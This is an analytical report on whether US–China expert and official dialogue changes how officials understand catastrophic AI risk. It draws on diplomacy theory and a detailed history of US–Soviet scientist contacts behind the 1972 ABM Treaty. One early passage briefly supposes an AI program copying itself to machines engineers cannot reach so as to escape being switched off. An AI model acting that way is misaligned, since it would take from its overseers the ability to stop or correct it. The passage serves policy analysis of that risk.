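# Whether sustained US–China dialogue changes how officials understand AI risk

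## How talks could change what officials believe, and how one could tell

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Experts from the two countries have met since 2019, mostly in unofficial settings, to discuss the dangers of those systems. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in 2024 and agreed on a new series in 2026. Some scholars and diplomats argue that people who meet repeatedly come to understand the danger in the same way and carry that understanding back to their governments. Others think that officials choose their words to suit interests, events and audiences, and that talks change little.

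AI risk here usually means catastrophic risk, the possibility of very large harm from AI through misuse, accident or loss of control. Misuse would include a terrorist group using an AI model to work out how to make and spread a lethal virus. Loss of control (in Chinese, 失控) means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. For example, a program that manages a company's computers might copy itself to machines that engineers cannot reach before they try to switch it off. An official can worry a great deal about terrorists making a virus, because the culprit is familiar, without believing that an AI system could ever behave like that program.

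Diplomats classify the meetings by who attends. Track 1 talks are between governments. Track 1.5 meetings include both serving officials and outside experts. Track 2 meetings include only experts and former officials, who can speak freely because they cannot commit anyone to anything. Because no serving officials attend, someone still has to take ideas from Track 2 meetings to a ministry.

Whether any of this changes minds is hard to establish. The meetings happen behind closed doors, and the public learns about official talks mostly from readouts, the summaries that each government writes and publishes with its own purposes in mind. An official who warns in public that AI could escape human control may believe it, or may just find it useful to say. Scholars of diplomacy have long faced this problem. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, warned in *Socialization in International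 Institutions* (2003) that preferences are hard to observe, and that it is even harder to tell whether a speech or an action reveals what someone thinks or serves a strategy. He tried to get round this by conducting anonymous interviews with officials in China, the United States and Canada between 1996 and 2001. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, a review of the resulting book, still singled out the difficulty of collecting evidence that social contact had caused the change in China's conduct.

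It helps to distinguish what officials say from what they believe and what they do. A minister can adopt a new phrase without changing their mind, or can change their mind and not act on it for years. Governments also pass rules for reasons unrelated to what their officials think about the technology.

### Experts and the governments that consult them

The best-known account of how expert knowledge enters foreign policy comes from the American political scientist Peter Haas. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) asked how decision makers who do not understand the technical side of a problem can identify their country's interest in it. He thought that leaders often work out that interest with the help of specialists, whereas many theories of international relations take it as given.

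He called such specialists an epistemic community, meaning a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and what would relieve it, tests of whether a claim in their field is valid, and a policy aim that they believe will improve human welfare. Computer scientists in Beijing and Berkeley would form an epistemic community on AI if they agreed that preventing catastrophe matters more than winning a race, that certain training methods can teach a system to resist correction, that a particular kind of experiment would show whether a system had learned to do so, and that governments should require that experiment before release.

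The definition leaves out many groups that also talk to governments. Economists as a profession share methods and causal theories but no common goal. A lobby has a goal but no shared causal beliefs that contrary evidence could overturn. According to Haas, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, and a lobby would not. In the special issue's study of whaling, the whale biologists qualified, but the whaling industry's managers and the environmental campaigners did not. The definition does not require the experts to be right, since Haas treated knowledge as accepted belief, whether or not it is correct. American and Chinese scientists could therefore agree about AI, persuade both governments and be mistaken.

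Governments turn to such people under uncertainty, by which Haas meant situations where a state's success depends heavily on what other states choose and nobody can fully estimate the consequences of acting. Leaders then need an account of how some physical or social process works and where it is likely to lead. Raw data and guesses about a rival's intentions do not help much. Haas's examples were the avoidance of nuclear war and the thinning of the ozone layer. It often takes a crisis to overcome bureaucratic habit, although a scientific finding can also provide the shock. In a crisis, leaders may no longer know which allies or strategies will keep them in power, and standing procedures stop working, so leaders are more open to a new way of thinking.

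Experts whom a leader consults can explain cause and effect, including who stands to gain or lose. They can show how a measure in one area creates problems in another, help a state define or redefine its interests, and draft policies. Leaders may also want experts to support a decision they have already made, share the blame if it fails, or give them a reason to wait. Haas accepted that leaders use experts this way, but noted that experts whom politicians use as cover sometimes move policy towards goals the politicians had not intended.

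Experts' influence tends to fade unless they take up posts in ministries, advisory committees, regulatory agencies or the secretariats of international organisations. In those posts they can rule out options before a minister sees them, though the minister still makes the final choice. Officials who adopt the experts' view may then press it on counterparts abroad, spreading it to governments whose own specialists took no part in the talks.

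Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), from the same special issue, traces how American ideas about nuclear arms control reached the Soviet Union. It treats the spread of ideas as a form of evolution with four steps. Experts work out a new understanding of a problem (innovation). Politicians choose it over competing ideas (selection), sometimes for reasons unrelated to its merits. The idea then spreads to other agencies and countries (diffusion), and it lasts, generally because a treaty, an office or a routine now embodies it (persistence, which Adler also calls retention). International dialogue contributes mainly to diffusion. Experts can innovate entirely at home, as Adler's Americans did, and each government makes its own selection. A dialogue may therefore succeed in spreading an idea but not affect policy, because nobody in power selected the idea.

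Haas saw limits to experts' influence on governments. Earlier studies had found that scientists had only a slight and passing influence on American policymaking, and states have often reacted differently to the same expert consensus. The special issue's chapter on the economic settlement after the Second World War found that agreement among experts mattered only in areas removed from political conflict. Haas concluded that the international distribution of power still strongly affects how far governments follow experts. This makes the theory harder to apply to AI, which both Washington and Beijing treat as a source of national power.

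*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) collects the stronger objections of later critics. Ronald Krebs argued that leaders may ask experts about pollution or the details of using military force, but seldom about the basic questions of international politics. He also suspected that experts may reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests more than their professional knowledge. David Toke thought governments may understand how to navigate a crisis better than experts do. James Sebenius and Claire Dunlop argued that epistemic communities end up bargaining and building coalitions like any other political actor. Krebs's suspicion matters most for US–China meetings, because a scholar from either country may present their government's position as a finding.

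Mai'a Davis Cross, the political scientist who collected these criticisms, responded by proposing that scholars ask how strong an epistemic community is instead of whether one exists. Her hypothesis was that a more cohesive community is more persuasive. She suggested four measures of cohesion: how the members' profession selects and trains them, how often and how well they meet (small informal meetings do more than large formal ones), how far they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. None of the four has a minimum level, and cohesion depends on their overall strength.

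Cross's examples come from the European Union. Member states give their ambassadors there instructions and can punish those who stray, yet the ambassadors tend to persuade their capitals of the merits of common action. When senior military officers receive rigid instructions that break with an existing consensus, they often stay away and send a deputy to read the instructions out. Cross's measures can be applied to meetings on AI by asking whether the same people come back each year, whether they keep in touch between sessions, whether they trained in the same laboratories, and whether they defend the group's view at home when it is unwelcome there. Cohesion is not enough, though, because ministers can ignore even a close-knit group.

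Cross also gives crises less weight than Haas did, and regards uncertainty as normal in world politics. A crisis may lead governments to consult experts, but they may not take the advice. The studies she summarises suggest that experts have more influence when they can reach top decision makers, shape the terms of a debate early, face divided competitors and make proposals that fit the norms of existing institutions.

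### What happens to the people in the room

Haas conceded that scholars had not clearly explained how decision makers come to accept what specialists tell them. Johnston addressed this gap by studying socialization, the process by which people in a group come to adopt its ideas and norms. He looked for it in individuals and small groups because individual delegates, rather than states, attend meetings. In *Social States*, a study of Chinese diplomats in international security institutions, Johnston (2007) names three processes: mimicking, social influence and persuasion.

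In mimicking, a newcomer copies a group's words and practices in order to function in it. A delegate whose first AI meeting is full of talk about "frontier models" will soon use the term too. Social influence means conforming to win a group's approval or avoid its blame, while private belief stays the same. It works only on people who care about that group. Persuasion is a change of belief produced by argument, without threat or reward. Johnston (2001), in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, complained that theorists had made socialization central to their work but left these processes largely unexamined. In a 2003 chapter, he added that they tended not to distinguish persuasion from social pressure.

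A delegate who talks about loss of control may have been persuaded of the risk or may only be trying to please the group, and outsiders can easily miss the difference. It should become clearer later, when the delegate is among people who do not care about the risk. A persuaded delegate should keep making the argument there, while one who spoke to please the group has little reason to.

Drawing on psychology, Johnston described how persuasion comes about. People may weigh new information and find that it outweighs what they thought before. They may take their cue from the speaker, giving more credit to a recognised authority or to someone they like and see often. Much also depends on the listeners themselves, on how firm their existing views are and how free they are to change them. These influences usually act together and are difficult to isolate. Johnston expected persuasion to be most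 likely under the following conditions:

- The listener has a strong motive to think hard about unwelcome information, for example because the situation is very new or threatening.
- The speaker is an authoritative member of a small, close group to which the listener belongs or wants to belong.
- The listener has few ingrained views that conflict with the message.
- The listener has some autonomy from superiors in the capital, because the issue is technical or because the superiors are ignoring it.

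AI looked promising on several of these counts when the contacts began, because the issue was new to most officials and a small number of scientists had great authority on both sides. Autonomy is more of a problem. Delegates receive tighter instructions once leaders take an interest in AI, so a dialogue that gains importance may lose some of its power to persuade. Johnston also observed that people resist new information when their existing attitudes are tied to many other beliefs, especially beliefs about potential enemies. An American official who is convinced that Beijing uses safety talks to slow down American companies will take a Chinese warning about loss of control as confirmation.

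Successful persuasion does not necessarily make people more cooperative. As Johnston pointed out, argument can also convince people that they are in competition with each other. Two delegations could leave a series of frank meetings each sincerely believing that the other will not slow down.

Dialogue could change what officials believe in Washington as well as in Beijing. Olson criticised *Social States* for ignoring how the other participants changed through dealing with China. *Pathways to socialisation* (2022) similarly argues that socialization can be reciprocal, and that it is hard to say whether China or the United States is socializing the other because each accepts some parts of the international order and contests others.

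### Learning and adaptation

A government that changes course after talks may have learned or adapted. It has learned if its officials' beliefs about how the world works have changed, and adapted if it has changed its behaviour or wording while keeping the same beliefs and goals. For example, a ministry might start requiring a shutdown test for AI systems because its officials now think such systems might resist being switched off, which would be learning, or because foreign customers ask for the test, which would be adaptation. The rule would be the same in either case, and the difference would show only in whether the ministry kept it once customers no longer asked for the test.

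Persuasion leads to learning, while mimicking and social influence lead to adaptation, at least at first. But officials can also learn from sources other than a foreign delegation. Haas defined learning fairly strictly, as acquiring new patterns of reasoning, which may lead a state to pursue new interests. In one of his examples, learning ended cooperation. Experts agreed that cooperating on international commodity agreements would bring no joint gains, and efforts to coordinate policy collapsed. Adaptation also has practical value. A shutdown test catches the same faults whatever the motives of the people who ordered it, though the requirement lasts only as long as the incentive behind it.

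### Other reasons for the same change

Jeffrey Checkel's *Why Comply?* describes scholars as split over why governments follow international norms. One camp points to coercion, material incentives and cost-benefit calculation, the other to social learning and norms. Checkel held that each explains important parts of why governments comply. For AI, there are three main alternatives to the view that talks changed minds.

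Officials may have learned about a risk from the technology itself or from an incident, rather than from talks. Officials in both capitals use AI systems, read many of the same technical papers and hear about the same failures. If official language changes shortly after a widely reported accident, the accident could explain the change without any dialogue. An incident and a dialogue can also work together. In Haas's account, shocks lead governments to consult experts. A government may prefer experts it already knows, including those it met through dialogue.

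Another explanation is domestic politics. Power can shift to a group with different views without anyone changing their mind. Johnston listed this among the standard explanations for why a state changes its behaviour after joining an international institution. If a security ministry takes over AI policy from an industry ministry, officials will probably write more about danger and less about growth. A change of administration in Washington can shift the emphasis in either direction.

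The wording may also serve status or bargaining. A government may speak of loss of control to look responsible to third countries, to press its rival to accept limits, or to get something in return, such as looser chip export controls. Part of this overlaps with what Johnston calls social influence. If officials change their wording to earn the respect of foreign counterparts, the talks have affected what they say but not what they believe. Officials who are only bargaining need not care about that respect.

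### Five tests

Haas and his colleagues tried to isolate the influence of experts by comparing policymakers in one country over time, and by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not. With only two countries and a few years of talks, there is less to compare, but five tests can still help. The timing of a change and the transfer of specific ideas mainly help to show whether contact caused the change. The other three tests are whether officials use the ideas at home, act on them even when that means giving something up, and hold on to them over time. These help to show whether officials believe what they say.

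If talks introduced an idea, officials should start using it after the relevant meeting, and those who attended should use it before those who did not. An official who used the idea before any contact did not get it from the talks. Timing alone proves little in AI, because a meeting, an accident and a new model may all fall within the same month in a busy year.

Researchers can look for the effect of talks by tracing a specific idea from one side to the other. General worry about AI could come from anywhere, but an unusual definition, a particular threshold or even a copied mistake can be followed through drafts, footnotes and lists of participants. Such a trail is strong evidence that text moved between the two sides, though it is little help in judging whether the person who copied the text believed it.

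Foreign counterparts may reward an official for expressing concern about AI risk, so it is stronger evidence of belief when the same official repeats the concern at home, in a congressional hearing, a Party journal or a training course for civil servants. But agencies also use frightening language at home to win budgets and powers, and officials know that foreigners read many of these domestic documents.

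Delaying a profitable product, paying for test laboratories or accepting outside inspection is stronger evidence of concern about AI risk than a sentence in a meeting readout, because it requires giving something up. These actions can also serve other aims. Strict rules on AI companies, for example, give a government more control over them. Inaction is harder to interpret, because an official may sincerely fear losing control of AI and still judge that slowing down alone would leave the country worse off.

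One sign that talks have changed what officials believe is that an idea survives a change of people or government. Adler calls this persistence, and it takes years to observe. If an idea outlives the minister who introduced it, or survives a quarrel that halts the talks, it has probably either convinced other people or found a place in an institution. But some phrases last only because nobody deletes them, and a real conviction can leave government with the one person who held it.

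An invented case shows how the explanations differ. In March, at a Track 1.5 meeting, a Chinese engineer proposes that before companies release an AI system, they hold a drill to prove they can stop every running copy within eleven minutes, an unusual figure that comes from the engineer's own experiments. In April, a faulty AI program halts work at a large port for a day. In May, the White House hands AI policy to a new office. In June, an American deputy secretary of commerce who attended the March meeting tells a conference in Geneva that governments must guard against loss of control and should consider shutdown drills. All four explanations fit the speech, but each gives a researcher reason to expect different further evidence.

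| Test | The talks persuaded | The port incident taught | Domestic politics decided | Status or bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Concern appears in March, first among those who attended | Concern appears after April, also among officials who never attended | Concern appears after May, along with new staff | Concern rises before summits and fades afterwards |
| Specific idea | The eleven-minute figure, with the engineer's reasoning | Details of the port failure, without the figure | Phrases from the new office's earlier papers | Broad phrases, or the other side's wording without its reasoning |
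| Domestic audiences | The same argument in closed budget meetings | The same argument, with the port as the example | Mostly at home, against rival agencies | Mostly abroad |
| Costly action | Drills for American companies, without a Chinese concession | Rules for ports and similar systems first | Rules that enlarge the new office's powers | Action only in exchange for something |
| Survival | The official still argues for drills in a later job | The rules last in agencies that dealt with the failure | The idea goes when the office loses power | The wording goes when the audience or the deal does |

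Real evidence will rarely fit only one explanation. The deputy secretary might cite the eleven-minute figure in a closed budget meeting in early April, before the port failure, and persuade no one until the failure gave colleagues a reason to listen. In that case, the incident would have motivated officials to adopt a remedy that came from the talks. The Geneva speech might also have been for show, with belief coming afterwards. Johnston noted that people dislike appearing inconsistent, and that new attitudes take hold more easily when they accompany a new, highly visible commitment. An official who has called for shutdown drills in front of the international press may find it easier to start believing in them than to explain why none are being held.

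## American and Soviet arms control experts, 1955–1991

The best-known case of experts helping to change a rival government's policy is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union began building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, and its leaders saw nothing wrong with it. In the years before the treaty, American scientists told Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings that such defences would make both countries less safe. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to defend their whole territory against missiles and to build no more than two defended sites, one around the capital and one around a base for long-range missiles. In 1974 they cut this to one site each. There is good evidence that some of the Soviet scientists came to agree with the Americans, but much less evidence about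 the leaders who made the decision.

### How American strategists developed arms control

In the mid-1950s each government mostly made disarmament proposals that the other was unlikely to accept. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country would let the other photograph its territory from the air. Moscow rejected it two weeks later. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) classes this outcome as an immediate failure.

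Between about 1958 and 1961, a group of American economists, physicists and strategists set a more modest goal than disarmament. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two of its leading writers, defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent if it came and less costly to prepare for. The United States and the Soviet Union could remain enemies and keep their nuclear weapons, as long as each could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Strategists call this a second-strike capability, and if both countries had it, neither would gain by firing first.

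This reasoning led to the odd conclusion that defending against missiles could make war more likely and speed up the arms race. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of them. The remaining 100 could still ruin the attacker, so neither country attacks. Then one country builds a defence that can stop 100 missiles. It would be of little use against a full attack, but it could stop the missiles left after a first strike. In a crisis, the country with the defence would be tempted to fire first, and its rival, knowing this, might fire even earlier. Between crises, the rival could build more missiles until enough would get through.

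Adler's case study, *The emergence of cooperation*, treats this theory as an American invention, developed by several factions that disagreed about much else. Some of their members had changed their minds while doing government research. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), directed the staff of a study on protecting Americans in a nuclear war and concluded that no defence could protect them. Many senior officers thought the theory strange, since it seemed to require leaving American cities exposed, but it spread quickly. The journal *Daedalus* devoted an issue to arms control in autumn 1960, and an enlarged edition sold out a printing of 20,000 copies. Wiesner became President Kennedy's science adviser, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, came to talk about the arms race in the same terms.

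### How the argument reached Moscow

Western participants in early technical talks with the Soviet bloc often expected to persuade the other side by logic, but were disappointed. In the early 1960s, researchers at RAND, an American defence research institute, found no sign that Soviet military planners were interested in the technical approach to arms control.

The Pugwash conferences began in 1957, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists to help end the arms race. Before then, Soviet and American scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear policy, according to Rani's review of the evidence, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. The Soviet government hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, so it chose the Soviet delegates and kept watch on them.

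The Americans took their case against missile defence to the Soviets through two channels in January 1964. On 16 January, William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), Foster suggested that both countries give up major anti-ballistic missile systems, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. Less than two weeks later, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the MIT engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. Because the official and unofficial approaches came so close together, later Soviet interest is difficult to credit to the scientists alone.

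The Soviet delegates at Udaipur were unconvinced, but the Americans kept trying in a smaller group, the Soviet–American Disarmament Study. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty chaired the American side. The group first met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964, off the record, and continued until 1975, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control*. These informal meetings seem to have mattered more than the large conferences. Rani relies mainly on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. His best evidence of persuasion concerns the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation, evidently Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Two Americans who met him before and after the informal meetings of 1964 thought the meetings had made him more sympathetic.

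The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev (2023) recalls that his superior at the foreign ministry, Kirill Novikov, believed an effective nationwide missile defence was practically impossible and that attempting one would provoke the Americans into building more offensive weapons. Novikov had him collect every American overture on the subject, whether to Dobrynin, a deputy foreign minister or scientists in the Pugwash movement. In late 1965 or early 1966, Timerbaev took the matter to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who understood it at once and asked for a note to the Communist Party's Central Committee proposing a full study. Gromyko signed the note almost the next day, after crossing out a three-month deadline.

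The note angered the weapons builders. Aleksandr Shchukin, one of the main thinkers behind the Soviet ABM programme, called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times to ask, somewhat sarcastically, how anyone could forbid defence. Even so, on 18 March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to find out whether the Americans would agree to limit ABM systems as part of a package with offensive weapons, but Foster did not like the package.

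Two years and two months had passed since Foster's lunch with Dobrynin. In Timerbaev's account, the idea advanced because a division head supported it and could get a paper to his minister. The scientists' reports were one part of his file. Timerbaev was writing decades later about a superior he admired, and he does not explain how Novikov arrived at his own view.

### Glassboro and the Moscow meeting

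Soviet leaders continued to argue for missile defence in public. Premier Alexei Kosygin did so in person in June 1967, when he met President Johnson and McNamara at Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes him as bemused while McNamara explained why defences were destabilising. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary probably written in early 1968, reports that before McNamara spoke, Kosygin had told Johnson that offensive weapons, developed "beyond reason", caused far more of the world's tension than defences did. Over lunch he complained that a recent speech by McNamara took a commercial approach to the problem, and that afternoon he said he was still shocked by its claim that offensive weapons were cheaper than defences.

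At Glassboro, Kosygin was mainly refusing to limit defences while offensive weapons went unchecked, so the later treaty does not prove that he changed his mind. He said he would agree with McNamara if the talks covered both, which was the package Dobrynin had been told to explore the year before the summit. Johnson and McNamara assured him that they meant both, but Kosygin still would not give them a date. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 25 June records him saying that he saw little prospect of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

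Doty's group took up the subject in Moscow that December. In October, Doty (1967) had written to McNamara that Kosygin had reportedly approved the plan, but the Americans could not be sure how their channel connected to Soviet decision-makers. Officials in Washington briefed the group before it left. According to the *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), nearly all the Russian specialists thought the most useful result would be to get the Soviets to official talks.

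The meeting, from 28 to 30 December 1967, was unofficial only in name. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies Shchukin, who sat at the table among the Soviet scientists, as a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production. Silent observers from the General Staff, the foreign ministry and the same commission sat along the back of the room, as did a KGB colonel. The American side included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant, who would help negotiate the treaty as President Nixon's national security adviser. By today's definitions this was a Track 1.5 meeting, and parts of the Soviet military heard the American argument directly rather than through the scientists.

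*U.S.-Soviet Discussions* (1967), the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' record, shows how far each man's views had moved. Doty argued that each side prepares for the worst, overreacts to the other and ends up less secure. His colleague George Rathjens gave the example that the United States was putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet defences. Shchukin disagreed, and later argued at length that improving defences was right at any level of armament and perfectly moral. He still rejected the American argument after hearing it repeatedly, nearly four years after Udaipur and almost two after he questioned Timerbaev in the Kremlin.

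Millionshchikov's position was less clear. He recalled that when Ruina proposed banning defences in 1964, the Soviet side opposed the idea and did not think it worth analysing, because memories of the Second World War were too vivid. Now he himself added to the agenda ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them "thin". Yet he said it was the Americans who had changed, since they were finally willing to discuss offence and defence together. He had a point, because the Americans had accepted in their discussion paper that the Soviet preference for treating the two together was the practical approach. He also had good reason to describe any agreement as an American concession, since a KGB colonel and several generals were listening.

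He said it was too early to take these questions to the government, because a leader would examine him like a student and he would not have the answers. The geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov complained that after ten years of conferences, governments had not put a single Pugwash proposal into effect. The meeting ended with a list of questions for further study, starting with whether the two sides could find acceptable limits on ABM defences.

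### From scientists to leaders

Six months later, on 1 July 1968, the two governments announced that they would negotiate on both offensive missiles and defences. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until late 1969. The talks ended in May 1972 with the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons, eight years and four months after Udaipur. The deal took its form from the Soviet package of 1966 and its limits on defences from what the Americans had asked for in 1964, so each side had taken something from the other.

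It is uncertain how much the scientists contributed to the Soviet decision. In *Arms Control Physics*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel writes that Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Millionshchikov helped persuade their government, but von Hippel joined these exchanges later and was not a witness. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* draws on Russian archives and interviews. In Rani's summary of its case, the Pugwash scientists had personal and institutional ties to the few leaders who decided on arms control, and those leaders noticed when a scientist and a military official disagreed over ABM limits at a 1967 conference. There is very little direct evidence that the scientists made the argument to the leaders themselves.

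Soviet officials began to give strategic reasons for limiting defences, both in public and in private talks with the Americans. Evangelista takes this as a sign that someone had explained the argument to them. Rani points out that the officials may have adopted American terms to make negotiation easier, which Johnston would call mimicking.

American leaders may also have signed for reasons other than conviction. Burr (2001) notes in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that Nixon's senior officials valued the treaty because it could check the growth of the Soviet nuclear threat. By then, missile defence was also in political trouble at home. The strategist Herman Kahn, who supported it, complained that about nine-tenths of the scientists who spoke publicly on defence were against it. Arms control thinking had helped turn those scientists against ABM systems, so it influenced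 the treaty through American politics as well as through Moscow.

### Cost, technical failure and fear

Soviet leaders had other reasons to give up missile defence, the first of which was cost. Foster raised it with Dobrynin at their lunch in 1964, and Timerbaev remembered ABM as a waste of billions of rubles. At Glassboro, Kosygin told Johnson that he was about to present a three-year budget and was under heavy pressure to spend more on peaceful purposes. A premier in that position would have found a treaty attractive because it saved money, whatever he thought about strategy. Cost is less convincing as the main motive, because the Soviet Union kept building nuclear warheads quickly after it signed.

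Technical failure is a stronger explanation. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff advised the White House in May 1966 that a few missiles carrying decoys could probably overwhelm the Moscow system. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) adds that the system was later found to be designed for only six or seven incoming missiles. If Soviet leaders knew this, they gave up very little by signing. Rani thinks two possibilities are about equally likely. Either all the leaders' technical advisers had lost faith in the technology, and the leaders would have signed anyway, or enough optimism remained for the scientists' argument to have been decisive.

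Technical failure does not entirely rule out an effect of the talks, because the Americans had been making two arguments. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, published in Physics Today, reports that a group of Soviet scientists recalled in the 1980s that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defences would be both futile and counterproductive. Soviet engineers could discover the futility from failed tests. It was harder to learn from tests that a defence could be dangerous even if it worked, which was the American theory's distinctive claim. To know whether Soviet leaders accepted that claim, one would want to see them give up a defence they expected to work, but they may not have had one in 1972.

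The third explanation is that the Soviets feared American defences and wanted a treaty to hold back a richer competitor before it got far ahead. *The emergence of cooperation* lists several Soviet motives besides persuasion, including America's technological lead, its new multiple warheads, and the wish for equal status and better relations. The timing gives this explanation some support. At Glassboro in 1967, Johnson said he was holding back full ABM deployment to leave room for talks, and Kosygin would not set a date. By the end of the year the Americans had decided to build a limited system, and in July 1968 Moscow agreed to negotiate. But in March 1966, before the American decision, Moscow had already told Dobrynin to explore limits, so fear of an American system already on order cannot explain where Soviet interest began.

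McDonnell's study of three earlier nuclear negotiations suggests that rivals can cooperate without sharing a theory. He found that agreements last when neither side expects to gain on the other, leaders look far ahead and cheating is hard to hide. The 1972 treaty seems to fit reasonably well, because both countries stayed exposed to attack and the large radars that a national defence needs are difficult to conceal. Expert meetings could have helped each government see that these conditions held, but they were not obviously needed.

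### Soviet forces after 1972

If Soviet leaders had fully accepted the American theory, the treaty should have changed how many nuclear weapons they thought they needed. With no nationwide American defence to overwhelm, a force that could survive a first strike would be enough. A chart in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) shows that the Soviet stockpile instead kept growing until 1985, thirteen years after the treaty. Rani doubts that it would have grown much faster without the treaty.

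That makes it hard to believe that Moscow had adopted arms control as a whole way of thinking, but a narrower change is still possible. An official could accept that defences were useless or dangerous and still want more missiles, for prestige, for bargaining or to answer the Americans, who were also adding warheads to each missile. One of the Soviet motives Adler lists is improving their position wherever the agreements set no limits.

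During the 1960s, Soviet military thinking shifted its emphasis from striking first in a crisis to being able to retaliate after an attack, which brought it closer to the American view. The head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who had probably discussed arms control with the Pugwash scientists, argued for deterrence at an important meeting on offensive forces. But much of the pressure for this shift came from the military, and Soviet articles were already debating a change of doctrine in 1964 and 1965, when discussions of missile defence with the Americans had barely begun.

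The American theory that rivals stop building weapons when the United States does may also have been wrong. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, disputes it. The Soviet build-up does not settle the argument, because neither country stopped building weapons.

### The Gorbachev years

Soviet scientists' response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the plan for space-based defences that President Reagan announced in 1983, is better evidence that they had accepted the argument. They were now using it themselves, nearly twenty years after Ruina had brought it to Udaipur. The fusion physicist Evgeny Velikhov set up a committee of Soviet scientists, which wrote to American colleagues to ask whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. The Americans replied that they wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened.

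Their letter served Soviet interests, since Moscow wanted to stop Reagan's plan, so the committee's advice to its own government is more telling. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, led studies that advised against copying the American programme, although a senior figure in the Soviet missile industry had proposed putting interceptors in orbit. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the committee preferred cheap countermeasures that could defeat an American system. The scientists gave their own government the same advice they gave foreigners, against the wishes of a powerful industry. But the advice rested largely on the weaknesses of space defences, so it is better evidence that the scientists thought such defences would fail than that they thought a working defence would be dangerous.

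Von Hippel (2021) recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* that the Americans who met the Soviet scientists hoped they were influential but did not know, and had never heard of Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1984 the Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev to Britain, and Velikhov became one of his close advisers. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and that August he stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same.

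Disagreement over verification had long stood in the way of a lasting test ban. American opponents claimed that the Soviets could muffle secret explosions in deep caverns, while Soviet officials were deeply suspicious of American demands for inspections. In October 1985 Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own monitoring. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had independently been working on a similar plan, which he presented at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov got government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement. On 9 July, American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their instruments to set up three stations around the main Soviet test site.

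The instruments arrived about nine months after Velikhov's proposal, while the ABM Treaty took more than eight years. Velikhov could go straight to Gorbachev, who had already stopped testing and needed a way to show that others could check. Letting American scientists work near a nuclear test site was also a real concession for a state that had long feared foreign inspectors. However, Gorbachev had decided to stop testing himself, and the scientists mainly gave him a way to make that decision credible.

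The same project met a different response in Washington, where Reagan did not want a test ban. Its American supporters had plenty of access to legislators, so they went to Congress. In August 1986 the House of Representatives passed a measure to halt all but the smallest American tests as long as the Soviets did the same. Supporters needed another six years to win enough votes in the Senate. President George H. W. Bush, who did not want a test ban either, signed a moratorium into law in October 1992.

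Evangelista concludes that international networks of scientists and activists were at times crucial in encouraging moderate Soviet policies, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. The publisher's summary of his book acknowledges that many observers think the networks had negligible influence and give Reagan sole credit for ending the Cold War. The test-site project fits a view between these two, because Velikhov's contacts gave Gorbachev something he could use quickly, but similar contacts had existed for years under leaders who used them less.

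Some later meetings also produced new ideas, which Rani found no sign of in the ABM case. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that his country dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as fuel for power stations. The Soviet Union collapsed two months later, but Mikhailov became Russia's atomic energy minister and the idea survived. From 1993 to 2013, Russian uranium from about 20,000 warheads supplied roughly half the fuel for American nuclear power stations, and the sales brought in about $17 billion. Neff had needed only one conversation with the right official, who could see that Moscow would be paid for the uranium.

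## Chinese arms control diplomats and scientists since the 1980s

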